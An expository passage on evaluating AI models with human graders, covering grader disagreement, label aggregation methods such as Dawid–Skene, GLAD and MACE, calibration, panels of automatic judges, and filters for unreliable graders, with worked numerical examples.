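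But these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and it isn't clear that more expertise would remove the rest. Doctors who graded within their own specialty disagreed about as often as others, although the researchers had to guess each doctor's specialty from the cases they graded. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual doctors lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because individual doctors grade inconsistently. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who saw the same borderline slide twice repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. No HealthBench doctor graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of their disagreement comes from such inconsistency.

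Treating disagreement as error can also be defended on principle. If every label is a legitimate view, an evaluator has no grounds for calling an AI answer wrong or a grader careless.

The opposing view is that disagreement often reflects real differences between people. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argue that crowd labels should show the range of reasonable interpretations of an item, and even claim that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative". Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues more moderately that labels can vary because people disagree, because the judgement is subjective or because several answers are plausible. The usual practice of minimising this variation, in Plank's view, wrongly assumes a single truth. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research on labelling from 2020 to 2025, call the result of this practice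 a "consensus trap".

This view is hard to dismiss because clearer instructions often produce agreement by making the choice for the graders. If all graders are told to count sarcasm as offensive, kappa will rise, but the agreement will reflect the instruction writer's decision rather than a discovery by the graders that sarcasm is offensive.

People also tend to stand by labels that others dispute. In the sentence-pair data that Chew and colleagues analysed, four graders explained each of their labels, and two months later they reviewed everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. The odds that graders rejected their own earlier label were about a third lower for ambiguous items than for clear ones. If labels on ambiguous items were mostly slips, we would expect the opposite. (Here too, the way the researchers identified ambiguous items may account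 for part of the result.)

Neither view works for everything that evaluators ask people to grade. If an AI model says that 17 × 24 is 398 and four out of five graders accept this, those four are wrong, because the product is 408. Aroyo and Welty exempt mathematics from their claim, but the exemption is too narrow. Other facts, such as Venus being closer to the Sun than Earth is, don't depend on a vote either. For items like these, disagreement is useful mainly as a sign that someone should check the label.

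Doctors grading the same medical recommendation can disagree for several reasons. Suppose a model advises a 70-year-old with slow-growing prostate cancer to have surgery, and one doctor approves while another would monitor the tumour. They may disagree about how often the operation causes complications, which is a factual question. They may be imagining patients in different general health, in which case the item needs more detail. Or they may agree on all of that but differ, as two patients might, in how they weigh a small risk of death against a larger risk of incontinence, which expertise can't settle.

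The evaluator can sometimes ask a better question, though. Doctors who disagree about surgery may still agree on whether the answer explained both options and their risks. This could be why HealthBench's graders disagreed no more often when the medicine was unsettled, since a good answer to such a question makes the uncertainty clear.

When graders judge whether a joke is offensive, the right label depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the question is whether the joke offends the grader, two people can give opposite labels and both be right. If it is whether most adults in a country would take offence, there is one correct answer, and a representative sample of graders can estimate it. If it is whether the joke breaks a website's rules, a trained moderator may know better than the crowd. Even when graders report only their own reactions, some labels are mistakes. A person who finds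 sarcasm offensive may miss it in "Whatever you say, boss", an example from Chew and colleagues.

### Separating mistakes from differences in judgement

For a real dataset, it is rarely obvious how much disagreement is error. Chew and colleagues offer a statistical framework for finding out. It extends their division of label error into parts due to the item, the grader and the moment by allowing each grader to have their own true label for an item:

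grader's own truth = shared truth + that grader's stable difference in interpretation

The three kinds of error then determine how reliably the grader expresses that truth. With the right data, the researchers can estimate the size of each component.

In the second round of the sentence-pair study, each grader judged whether the others' labels made sense. These judgments can help explain why graders disagree. Some items may draw more objections than others regardless of who judges them, which suggests one shared truth that is hard to see. Or particular pairs of graders may keep accepting each other's labels while rejecting other people's, which suggests groups with different interpretations.

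Chew and colleagues' estimates only partly support their conclusion that individual truths fit the data better than a single shared one. Their formal condition for individual truths requires the variance due to particular pairs of people, and to the person who wrote the label, to be much larger than the variance due to the item, but here it was smaller. The variance due to pairs was 0.23, and the variance due to the item was 0.94. The largest component, 1.16, came from differences in how strictly people judged labels, and a strict judge doesn't necessarily have a different idea of the truth. The study had only four graders and one task. The researchers note that two people might agree consistently because they share a shortcut or had the same training.

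Whether errors vary more by item or by grader also depends on how error is defined. The earlier finding that they varied more by item came from counting any departure from the consensus as an error. When the researchers counted only labels that graders later rejected themselves, errors varied mostly by grader, and the item hardly mattered. An evaluator who runs this kind of analysis has to decide what counts as a mistake before looking for where mistakes come from.

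If a shared truth fits the graders' labels, Chew and colleagues would have evaluators improve the items and instructions and score the model by ordinary accuracy. If individual truths fit better, they would have evaluators keep the disagreement and score the model against it.

### Scoring against all the labels

Suppose ten people judge a joke, and seven call it offensive. A majority vote makes "offensive" the reference label and discards the other three opinions. An evaluator can instead score against the full distribution by comparing the model's probabilities with the graders' 70% and 30% and adding up the squared differences. A model that gives "offensive" a probability of 70% has no error. A model that gives it 99% has an error of 0.29² + 0.29² = 0.17, though a majority vote would count both models as correct.

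Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each label, it multiplies the share of graders who chose that label by the logarithm of the ratio of that share to the model's probability, then adds up the results. It is zero for a perfect match and becomes very large if the model gives a near-zero probability to a label that many graders chose.

The most obvious drawback of this kind of scoring is that it needs many more labels. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) warns that a few graders cannot capture the full diversity of opinion. If 70% of a population finds a joke offensive, the share among five random graders will typically be off by √(0.7 × 0.3 / 5), or about 20 percentage points. Reducing that error to five points takes 84 graders. For the 2,000 answers in the running example, that would mean 168,000 labels instead of 10,000. HealthBench has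 exactly two graders for 94% of its cases, which is too few to score individual items this way.

Comparing two models takes fewer labels per item than measuring either model's error accurately. With squared error, chance variation among the graders adds the same amount to every model's expected error, so this amount cancels when the evaluator subtracts one model's error from the other's. A few graders per item may be enough to rank models if there are many items, although each model's measured error will be too high.

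Careless graders are a harder problem, because their mistakes look like opinions in a distribution of labels. Suppose one grader in ten clicks at random when asked whether 17 × 24 is 408. About 5% of the labels will be wrong, and against these labels a model that is certain of the right answer will score worse than one that gives it a probability of 95%. Evaluators who want to preserve disagreement therefore still have to remove errors. They also have to choose whose disagreement to preserve, because 84 workers from one platform may not resemble the people who will use the model.

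### Items with several defensible labels

Even a distribution of single choices doesn't show whether a grader considered more than one label reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the instructions force such graders to choose one. Suppose half the graders label a joke toxic and half label it harmless. The two groups may firmly disagree, or all the graders may think either label is defensible and pick one more or less at random. The researchers prove that an evaluator can't distinguish these cases using the choices alone, unless the instructions told graders what to do when several labels fit.

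This matters when evaluators choose an automatic judge, an AI model that labels items in place of a human grader. They usually pick the model that agrees best with human labels. But a model and a person can accept the same set of labels for an item and still give different ones when allowed only one. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual method could select a judge that performed as much as 31% worse than the one chosen by their method, which compares the full sets of labels that people and models accept. In an earlier version of the study, with eight models rating comments for toxicity, the usual method ranked the best judge seventh.

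These results depend on assumptions about which other labels graders would have accepted. The researchers had to simulate this because the existing datasets recorded only one choice per grader, and they tried a range of values based on how AI models behaved. The 31% is therefore better evidence of how badly the usual method could fail than of how often it does. When the researchers assumed that few people would have accepted a second label, comparing the distributions of single choices with the Kullback–Leibler divergence worked nearly as well as their method. Its advantage became substantial once roughly 20% to 30% of the people who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one.

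The cheapest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell graders exactly when to use it. Evaluators can also ask graders to tick every label they consider reasonable, which costs more per item because it takes more thought. They may need to do this for only part of the dataset, since in the simulations, collecting both kinds of answer for a sample of 100 was enough to correct the rest almost as well as having complete data.

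With this information, people who use the labels can decide how to treat borderline cases. A moderator of a children's website might remove any joke that at least 20% of graders think someone could reasonably call toxic, while a forum for comedians might set the threshold at 80%.

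## Combining several labels into one reference label

The evaluator in the running example has five marks for every answer, and the simplest way to combine them is a majority vote. An answer counts as right if at least three of the five workers marked it right. If each worker is correct 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three are correct is

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.942

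So 94.2% of the reference labels are correct. Chatbot A's measured accuracy is now 0.9 × 0.942 + 0.1 × 0.058, or 85.4%, and chatbot B's is 80.9%. Their true accuracies are 90% and 85%, and one worker's marks gave 74% and 71%. The measured gap is now 4.4 points, about 2.6 times its standard error, up from 1.5 times with a single worker.

Each additional pair of workers improves accuracy by less. Three workers give 89.6% correct labels, five give 94.2%, seven give 96.7% and nine give 98.0%. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues point out in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008) that adding a fourth worker to three doesn't improve accuracy if a coin toss settles ties.

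That paper did much to persuade language researchers that crowdsourced labels were usable. Snow and colleagues had ten Mechanical Turk workers label each item in five tasks, and paid $25.82 for 21,690 labels. In rating emotions in headlines, the average of four workers agreed with experts about as well as another expert did. In deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the majority of ten workers matched the expert key 89.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 91% to 96% of the time. In a third task, workers chose the meaning of "president" in 177 passages, and the majority differed from the key only once. In that passage, the key wrongly labeled "the Egyptian president" as the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers chose a different meaning.

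### When voting doesn't help

These gains depend on workers making different mistakes. Suppose each worker is still correct 80% of the time, but one answer in ten misleads all five, and their other mistakes are independent. The majority is then correct on 89.0% of answers, and adding workers cannot raise this above 90%. If the workers share all their mistakes, the majority is no more accurate than one worker.

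Voting can also make an error more frequent if each grader is more likely than not to make it. In the study by Palod and colleagues, graders of entrance-exam problems accepted about 61% of right answers and 53% of wrong ones. A majority vote of five independent graders like these would accept 70% of right answers and 56% of wrong ones. The vote would tell right from wrong slightly better than one grader, but it would also accept more wrong answers.

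### Weighted votes

A majority vote also treats all graders as equally good. Suppose Ana is correct 90% of the time and Ben and Cem 60% each, and right and wrong answers are equally common. Ana marks an answer right, and the other two mark it wrong. There are two ways this could have happened:

- The answer is right, so Ana is correct and the others are both mistaken: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144
- The answer is wrong, so Ana is mistaken and the others are both correct: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

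The odds are 4 to 1 that Ana is correct, although the majority disagrees with her. A weighted vote gets this result by giving a grader with accuracy p a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). Ana's weight is 2.20, and Ben's and Cem's are 0.41 each. A grader who is correct half the time has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their "right" counts as evidence of "wrong".

To use these weights, the evaluator needs to know how accurate each grader is. Snow and colleagues measured this with expert labels, using a separate figure for each kind of mistake. Weighting raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 points on the sentence task and 3.4 points on a task about the order of events. Without expert labels, the problem looks circular, because the evaluator needs the correct labels to rate the graders whose ratings would be used to find those labels.

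### The Dawid–Skene method by hand

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a method for estimating the correct labels and the graders' accuracy when neither is known in advance. The method guesses the correct labels, uses the guesses to rate the graders, uses the ratings to improve the guesses, and repeats. Dawid and Skene wrote the paper with errors in patient records in mind.

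Suppose Ana, Ben and Cem mark 100 answers, half of which are right. The evaluator doesn't know how many are right or how accurate the graders are. The table shows how often each combination of marks occurs, with counts that exactly match accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%. The last two columns show the method's estimate of the probability that an answer with those marks is right.

| Ana | Ben | Cem | Answers | Majority label | After one round | At the end |
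|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 17 | right | 98% | 95% |
| right | right | wrong | 12 | right | 82% | 90% |
| right | wrong | right | 12 | right | 82% | 90% |
| right | wrong | wrong | 9 | wrong | 31% | 80% |
| wrong | right | right | 9 | right | 69% | 20% |
| wrong | right | wrong | 12 | wrong | 18% | 10% |
| wrong | wrong | right | 12 | wrong | 18% | 10% |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 17 | wrong | 2% | 5% |

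**Step 1: start from the majority labels.** These make 50 answers right and 50 wrong.

**Step 2: estimate each grader's error table.** An error table lists how often a grader gives each label for each true label. Of the 50 answers that the majority marked right, Ana marked 17 + 12 + 12 = 41 right, or 82%. Ben marked 17 + 12 + 9 = 38 right, or 76%, and so did Cem. The figures for wrong answers are the same. These initial estimates are too low for Ana and too high for Ben and Cem, because the two of them sometimes outvoted her when she was correct.

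**Step 3 recomputes the probability of each true label.** Nine answers were marked right by Ana alone. If such an answer is right, the probability of its three marks is 0.82 × 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.047. If it is wrong, the probability is 0.18 × 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.104. Half of all the answers are right by majority vote, so the starting odds are even, and the probability that the answer is right is 0.047 / (0.047 + 0.104), or 31%.

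**Step 4 repeats steps 2 and 3 with these probabilities in place of the majority labels.** The nine answers now count as 9 × 0.31 = 2.8 right answers and 6.2 wrong ones. Ana's estimated accuracy falls to 78%, but Ben's and Cem's fall further, to 70%, so her mark counts for relatively more in the next round.

In the sixth round, the probability for those nine answers passes 50%, and the method starts to choose Ana's labels. The probability takes hundreds of rounds to reach 80%, the same 4-to-1 odds as before. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". A computer gets through the rounds quickly, but a program that stopped after five would return the majority labels.

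The majority labels in this example are 79.2% correct, which is worse than using Ana's marks alone. The final labels are 90% correct because they always follow Ana.

### What the method assumes

The Dawid–Skene method's first assumption is that graders' mistakes are independent once the true label is fixed. When they aren't, the method can do much worse than a majority vote. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are right, and three honest workers grade them with independent mistakes and 80% accuracy. Two more workers paste every answer into the same AI model, which is correct 70% of the time. A majority vote gets 84.8% of the labels right. The Dawid–Skene method does worse because the two copiers always agree with each other, which raises their estimated accuracy. After the first round, it estimates their accuracy at 88% and the honest workers' at 72%. In the second round, it chooses the copiers'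 label even when all three honest workers disagree with it. It ends up estimating the copiers' accuracy at 100%, so only 70% of its labels are correct, but it assigns each of them a probability of 100%.

The method also needs enough labels from each grader. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the number of labels needed grows at least in proportion to the number of graders times the square of the number of options. A grader's error table has two unknown numbers for right-or-wrong marks and 20 for a five-point scale. Even two can be hard to estimate from few labels. In the sentence task that Snow and colleagues ran, many workers labelled only 20 items, the minimum. If a worker marks 20 answers from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, only about two answers will be wrong, far too few to measure how well that worker catches wrong answers.

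Finally, graders have to be better than chance overall, because the labels alone can't rule out that every grader is usually wrong. Starting from the majority labels assumes that most graders are usually right, which is false for a task that misleads most of them.

### Hard items and random clicking

The Dawid–Skene method assumes that a grader is equally reliable on every item with the same true label. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), which introduced a method called GLAD. In GLAD, the chance that a grader labels an item correctly is

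1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the grader's ability and β is how easy the item is. A grader with α = 2 is correct 98% of the time on an easy item with β = 2, but only 62% of the time on a hard one with β = 0.25. For a weaker grader with α = 0.5, the figures are 73% and 53%. GLAD estimates all the abilities and difficulties along with the labels, again by going back and forth between them.

In GLAD's formula, a grader with positive ability always has at least a 50% chance of labeling an item correctly, however hard the item is. The model therefore doesn't account for answers that fool most competent graders, such as confidently worded mistakes. When graders agree on such an answer, GLAD will tend to treat their agreement as evidence that they are correct.

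Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) instead made the model simpler in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*. In MACE, a grader either gives the true label, with probability θ, or ignores the item and picks a label from personal habit, such as always clicking the first option. The researchers admit that real graders also make honest mistakes. They chose the simpler model because it leaves only five numbers to estimate per grader on a five-point scale, instead of 20.

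For right-or-wrong marks, θ is the fraction of the true gap between two chatbots that remains in a grader's marks. Suppose a grader pays attention 60% of the time and otherwise always clicks "right". This grader accepts every right answer and rejects 60% of wrong ones, so the gap shrinks to 1 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.6 of its true size. The fraction is still θ whatever the grader clicks when not paying attention.

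### How much better than a majority vote?

On real data, the improvement over a majority vote is usually a few points, and sometimes nothing. Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three of the datasets from Snow and colleagues, which have ten labels per item. MACE was 93% accurate on the sentence task, compared with 90% for a majority vote, and 94% accurate on the order of events, compared with 93%. Both scored 99% on the meanings of "president", because nearly every worker was correct. More complicated models did no better than MACE on any of these tasks.

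Whitehill and colleagues report a larger gain on a harder task, telling smiles of enjoyment from merely social ones. Twenty workers labelled 160 photographs, and two certified experts supplied the key. GLAD matched the experts on 78.1% of the photographs and a majority vote on 71.9%, a difference of ten photographs. (Always answering "social" would have scored 64%.)

In a simulation with 50 graders and equal numbers of easy and hard images, GLAD was wrong on 4.5% of images, Dawid–Skene on 8.4% and a majority vote on 11.2%. This is a best case for GLAD, since the images differed in the way it assumes. Nearly all the graders must also have been poor, barely better than guessing on hard images. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad graders as 25 to 1, but that looks reversed, because with 48 good graders a majority vote would almost never be wrong.

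*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* treats it as established that such models find correct labels better than voting does. Yet *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) notes that most people still used a majority vote. It recommends models with error tables mainly when items have three labels or fewer, or when some graders are very bad. That fits the results above, because a vote among ten decent graders leaves few errors for a model to correct. Even when each item has few labels, a model needs many labels from each grader. Three graders who each label 2,000 answers provide enough data, but 300 graders who label 20 each do not, though both groups produce 6,000 labels.

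### Can the stated confidence be trusted?

All of these methods can attach a probability to each label. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) examines whether these probabilities are accurate. If a method is well calibrated, about 80% of the labels it gives a probability of 80% are correct. The researchers grouped labels by probability, compared each group's average probability with the share of its labels that were correct, and averaged the differences. Over 39 datasets with human graders, the average error was 12.0 percentage points for a majority vote, 13.6 for Dawid–Skene and 13.7 for GLAD.

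The methods err in opposite directions. Treating the share of votes as a probability makes a majority vote underconfident. Suppose four of the five workers in the running example mark an answer as right. The share is 80%, but if right and wrong answers are equally common, the odds that the answer is right are 64 to 1. Even with 1,000 independent workers, the share would stay near 80%, although the majority would practically always be correct. Singer and colleagues prove that in a very large crowd, the share of votes is well calibrated only if graders practically never make mistakes.

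Dawid–Skene and GLAD are overconfident. The researchers prove that such a method would be perfectly calibrated if its model and error rates were correct, so the overconfidence must come from wrong assumptions or inaccurate estimates. Shared mistakes are a likely cause, because a model that assumes labelers err independently counts the same mistake several times as separate evidence. The study doesn't test this explanation, and its theory also assumes independence.

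One remedy is temperature scaling, which makes all of a method's probabilities more or less extreme. The evaluator chooses the amount using items with known labels. For an overconfident method, scaling might turn every 99% into 91%. It reduced the average error of Dawid–Skene from 13.6 points to 5.9, but the average error of a majority vote only from 12.0 to 10.6. Averaging the vote shares with Dawid–Skene's probabilities before scaling reduced the majority vote's error to 8.5 points, but scaling alone worked better for Dawid–Skene. Scaling never changes which label is the most probable, so it makes no difference to an evaluator who keeps only the labels.

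An evaluator who wants an accurate score has a reason to keep the probabilities instead of choosing the more probable label. Suppose the evaluator knows that the five workers are each 80% accurate and that chatbot A is right 90% of the time, figures of the kind Dawid–Skene estimates. If three workers reject one of A's answers and two accept it, those marks are four times as likely if the answer is wrong as if it is right. But A is right nine times as often as it is wrong, so the answer still has a 69% chance of being right. Always choosing the more probable label makes 96.8% of A's reference labels correct, up from 94.2% with a majority vote. But it makes the comparison between the chatbots worse. A scores 92.0% and B 88.4%, a gap of 3.7 points instead of 4.4, because 26% of wrong answers now pass as right.

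Adding up the probabilities avoids this problem. The disputed answer counts as 0.69 of a right answer, and the totals average 90% for A and 85% for B, which are the true figures. This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated and the evaluator estimates the share of right answers separately for each chatbot. Using a single share of 87.5% for both would move the expected scores closer together, to 89.3% for A and 85.7% for B.

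Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) do something similar for win rates in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*. Their version of Dawid–Skene treats the win rate as one of the unknowns and estimates it directly from the verdicts of several automatic judges. They report more accurate win rates on six datasets. On three of these, the competing systems were artificial: the researchers had assigned 80% of the outputs that people preferred to one side. (Expert labels can also correct a score directly, which a later section covers.)

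### Panels of automatic judges

Automatic judges are cheap enough for several to label every item, and the same methods can combine their labels. Having too few labels from each judge is then less of a problem, unless the test is small. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) used 100 random panels of five AI models to rate summaries, chat replies and translations. The table gives the rank correlation between the combined ratings and human ratings, first for samples of 50 items and then for the full sets of 1,600 summaries, 360 replies and 19,725 translated segments. The trimmed mean drops each item's highest and lowest ratings before averaging.

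| Method | Summaries, 50 | Summaries, all | Replies, 50 | Replies, all | Translations, 50 | Translations, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.536 | 0.558 | 0.718 | 0.705 | 0.439 | 0.438 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| GLAD | 0.510 | 0.537 | 0.718 | 0.712 | 0.445 | 0.437 |
| MACE | 0.528 | 0.540 | 0.718 | 0.712 | 0.443 | 0.434 |
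| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.450 | 0.439 |

Dawid–Skene does worse than a plain average on all three tasks with 50 items, but better on all three with the full sets. A judge's error table for a five-point scale has 20 unknowns, too many to estimate reliably from 50 ratings. Dawid–Skene also ignores the order of the scale, so how a judge uses a 5 doesn't help it estimate how the judge uses a 4. Ahn's own method, AGORA, uses that order and needs only five numbers per judge, one for how sharply the judge's ratings respond to quality and four for the judge's cutoffs between ratings.

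AGORA has the highest correlation in every column, but its lead over the plain mean is at most 0.027. On the summaries, the trimmed mean achieves more than half of that lead without estimating anything. Ahn also warns that AGORA inherits any bias all the judges share, since it learns only from their ratings.

Shared bias may be a bigger problem for AI judges than for people, because many models have learned from similar data. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), Ba, Mancenido and Pan measured how often a panel's majority contradicted the reference label on five benchmarks, and found rates from 19% to 37%. On Chatbot Arena, where people had chosen the better of two answers, a panel of 17 judges got 34% of items wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, the panel would do that badly only if each judge were correct about 55% of the time. Some of these "errors" are probably differences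 in taste, since another person might have sided with the panel. Taste is a less likely explanation for the results on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, where the majority of 17 judges was wrong on 23% of items.

An evaluator could send the doubtful items to people and accept the panel's labels for the rest. Dawid–Skene's probabilities help identify the doubtful items, but not well enough. In the half of the Chatbot Arena items where these probabilities showed the most certainty, the panel was wrong 22% of the time. Ba and colleagues reduced this to 19.5% with a score that also reflects whether judges change their verdicts when the answers appear in the opposite order. On MMLU, the error rate in the most trusted half was 9.3% with Dawid–Skene and 6.2% with their score, although the data included no swapped answers.

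Swapping the order of the answers can expose errors that a vote count would not reveal. In one Chatbot Arena comparison, every judge on the panel preferred one answer and the human preferred the other. The model that Ba and colleagues fitted to the panel showed that its verdict was unusually sensitive to the order of the answers.

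## Filtering out unreliable graders

The Dawid–Skene method and MACE keep every grader's labels but give unreliable graders little weight. Many evaluators instead filter out graders they identify as unreliable, discarding all their labels. Suppose three of five graders are correct 80% of the time and the other two guess at random. For items marked right or wrong, the majority label is correct 82.4% of the time, and removing the two guessers raises this to 89.6%. But if all five graders are 80% accurate and a filter wrongly removes two, the majority label's accuracy falls from 94.2% to 89.6%.

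### Tests with known answers

A gold question is an item with a known answer that the evaluator mixes into the ordinary work. In a qualification test, graders answer such questions before the work begins. Both can catch graders who try but can't do the task, as well as those who don't try.

A handful of questions measures a person's accuracy poorly, though. Take ten gold questions and a pass mark of eight. If a grader answers each one correctly with probability p, the chance of passing is

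45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

where the terms are the chances of exactly eight, nine and ten correct answers. For p = 0.9 this comes to 93%, so a very good grader fails 7% of the time. For p = 0.6 it comes to 17%, so about one poor grader in six passes. Other tests make different trade-offs:

| Pass mark | 90% accurate, fails | 80% accurate, fails | 60% accurate, passes | Coin-tosser passes |
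|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 7% | 32% | 17% | 5% |
| 9 of 10 | 26% | 62% | 5% | 1% |
| 15 of 20 | 1% | 20% | 13% | 2% |
| 16 of 20 | 4% | 37% | 5% | 0.6% |

A stricter pass mark rejects more poor graders but also more good ones. Asking more gold questions reduces both kinds of error, except for graders whose accuracy is close to the pass mark, such as the 80% workers in the running example. The extra questions also cost money. In the study by Snow and colleagues, many workers labelled only 20 items, so ten gold questions would make up a third of their paid work.

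The quality of the graders who pass also depends on who applied. If half the applicants are 90% accurate and half are 60% accurate, 15% of those who pass the first test in the table are from the less accurate group. If four in five applicants are from that group, its share of those who pass rises to 42%.

A worker who marks every answer correct will pass if nine of the ten gold questions show correct answers, but fail if only five do. A single wrong gold answer penalizes graders who get that question right, raising the failure rate of a 90% accurate grader from 7% to 21%. Doing well on clear-cut questions is also weak evidence that a grader will do well on hard ones. The lesson graders that Hardy studied had all passed a certification exam, yet they agreed only weakly about real lessons.

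The cheapest way to screen workers is by their record on the platform, usually the share of their past work that clients approved. This filters out very few people, because clients approve nearly everything. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers on Prolific had approved 99.6% of the submissions made with ChatGPT and 99.7% of the rest. The researchers had also approved all 60 of the AI-assisted submissions known to come from studies that prohibited AI. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) admitted only people with approval rates above 98%, but most of their Mechanical Turk participants still showed signs of using a chatbot.

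### Attention checks, time limits and repeated items

An attention check asks graders to do something any reader can do, such as choosing "disagree" on the third line. It catches graders who aren't reading, but it doesn't catch an attentive grader who can't tell whether a physics answer is right.

Removing every grader who fails an attention check wrongly excludes some attentive people, most of whom slipped only once. If attentive graders miss 2% of checks, a five-check test with no failures allowed removes almost 10% of them. Allowing one failure cuts that loss to 0.4% and still catches 81% of graders who miss half the checks. Varying the kind of check also helps, according to earlier work by Abbey and Meloy summarised in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026).

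Comprehension checks, which ask about a passage the person has just read, are harder to pass by luck. Xu and Malkin put one in a survey about drones. Of the 46 participants they suspected of using a chatbot, 67.4% answered it correctly, compared with 90.9% of the other 153. Filtering on this question would have removed 15 suspected chatbot users and 14 other people, and left 31 suspected chatbot users in the data.

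Minimum time limits filter out work that a person finished too fast to have read the material. Velutharambath and colleagues dropped responses to their survey that took under two minutes, a safe margin when the median was almost 14. The margin is much smaller on short grading tasks, so a strict limit will remove experienced graders who recognise an easy item at once. Careless workers can easily get past a lenient limit by waiting before they click.

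Speed is also a doubtful sign of chatbot use. Of the 44 researchers in that survey who had noticed AI-written responses, 28 named unusually fast completion as a signal. But Xu and Malkin found that suspected chatbot users took longer, with a median of 607 seconds compared with 372 for everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant, and it may reflect the platform more than chatbot use, since 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk and most of the other participants came from Prolific. Still, the result doesn't support using a minimum completion time to keep chatbot users out.

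Another option is to show a grader the same item twice and see whether the label changes. If a grader's mistakes are independent each time, one who is 90% accurate will repeat a right-or-wrong label 82% of the time, one who is 60% accurate 52% of the time, and a coin-tosser 50% of the time. Repeats therefore help identify good graders but hardly distinguish poor ones from coin-tossers. They also miss anyone who makes the same mistakes each time, including a worker who marks every output as correct. And if the repeated items are borderline, the filter removes competent people. The pathologists mentioned earlier, who repeated their own diagnosis of borderline slides only 53% of the time, would have looked like coin-tossers.

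### Agreement with the other graders

All these filters need known answers or extra questions, but a filter based on agreement needs only the labels the evaluator already has. It works when mistakes are independent and most graders are usually right. In the running example, two workers agree on 68% of items, while a worker who answers by coin toss agrees with either of them on 50%. That difference is clear over 2,000 answers but not over 20, where chance alone typically moves the 68% by about ten points.

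The same idea extends to written answers. *Quality Control for Crowd Workers and for Language Models* scores workers by how similar their short answers are to other people's, then gives higher-scoring workers more weight and repeats the scoring. The method assumes that each question has a single correct answer.

The weakness of such filters is that they are circular. The majority decides who is a good grader, and the good graders then form the majority. Here is a case where that goes badly wrong. A chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and 15 of the wrong ones are confidently worded. Three honest workers mark everything correctly except those 15, which fool them. A fourth worker clicks "right" every time. The fifth looks things up and makes no mistakes. The majority then accepts 95 answers, and the workers compare as follows:

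| Worker | Agreement with the majority | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three honest workers | 100% | 85% |
| The one who always clicks "right" | 95% | 80% |
| The one who looks things up | 85% | 100% |

A rule that requires 90% agreement removes the only worker who was always correct and keeps the one who never read anything. The remaining four workers all agree on 95 of the 100 answers, up from 80 before the removal, so the data look cleaner. But the chatbot's measured accuracy is still 95%, although its true accuracy is 80%.

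The filter can exclude a whole group of graders when the labels are matters of judgement. In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024) imagine graders from two countries at war labelling texts about who is winning. If most of the graders come from one country, those from the other will look unreliable, however careful they are.

They instead compare each grader's labels with that grader's other labels. They give a language model ten of a grader's labels on possibly offensive comments, have it predict the rest, and remove the grader if the predictions are poor. One grader they removed had marked "Can't wait to see you guys" as offensive and a crude sexual joke as harmless. This filter and CrowdTruth, an agreement-based method, flagged mostly different people. Of everyone flagged by either method, both flagged 35% to 40% in one dataset and under 21% in the other.

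That makes self-consistency a real alternative, though the evidence that it improves the labels is weak. Dutta and colleagues report that after filtering, the language model was better at predicting each political group's combined labels. But they had removed the graders whose labels the same model predicted poorly, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. At the threshold they favoured, the filter also removed about 30% of the graders in one dataset and 45% in the other. It would keep a grader who always clicks "offensive", because that grader is easy to predict. The researchers also concede that the method can't reliably distinguish a careless contradiction from a justified distinction between two similar comments.

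### What an alpha of 0.68 shows after filtering

*Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, October 2026) used an extensive series of filters to build a dataset for testing whether AI models have common sense about durations. About 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers read tweets from 2020 and judged how long each tweet's author would stay in the tagged city: up to a day, up to 30 days, or longer.

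They accepted only workers with approval rates above 95%, set a minimum of five seconds per task, and discarded about 30% of the labels for failed checks or random clicking. In each batch, they then estimated every worker's competence with MACE, which infers it from patterns of agreement among workers' labels. They removed the least competent worker, recomputed Krippendorff's alpha, and repeated the process until alpha reached 0.6, a level they regard as substantial agreement. The final alpha averaged 0.68. They had collected five labels per task and kept an average of 2.5 per tweet.

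The average alpha of 0.68 is very weak evidence that the labels are right, because the researchers kept removing graders until alpha was at least 0.6, so the average could not have been below 0.6. Without that filtering, an alpha of 0.68 would ordinarily be respectable.

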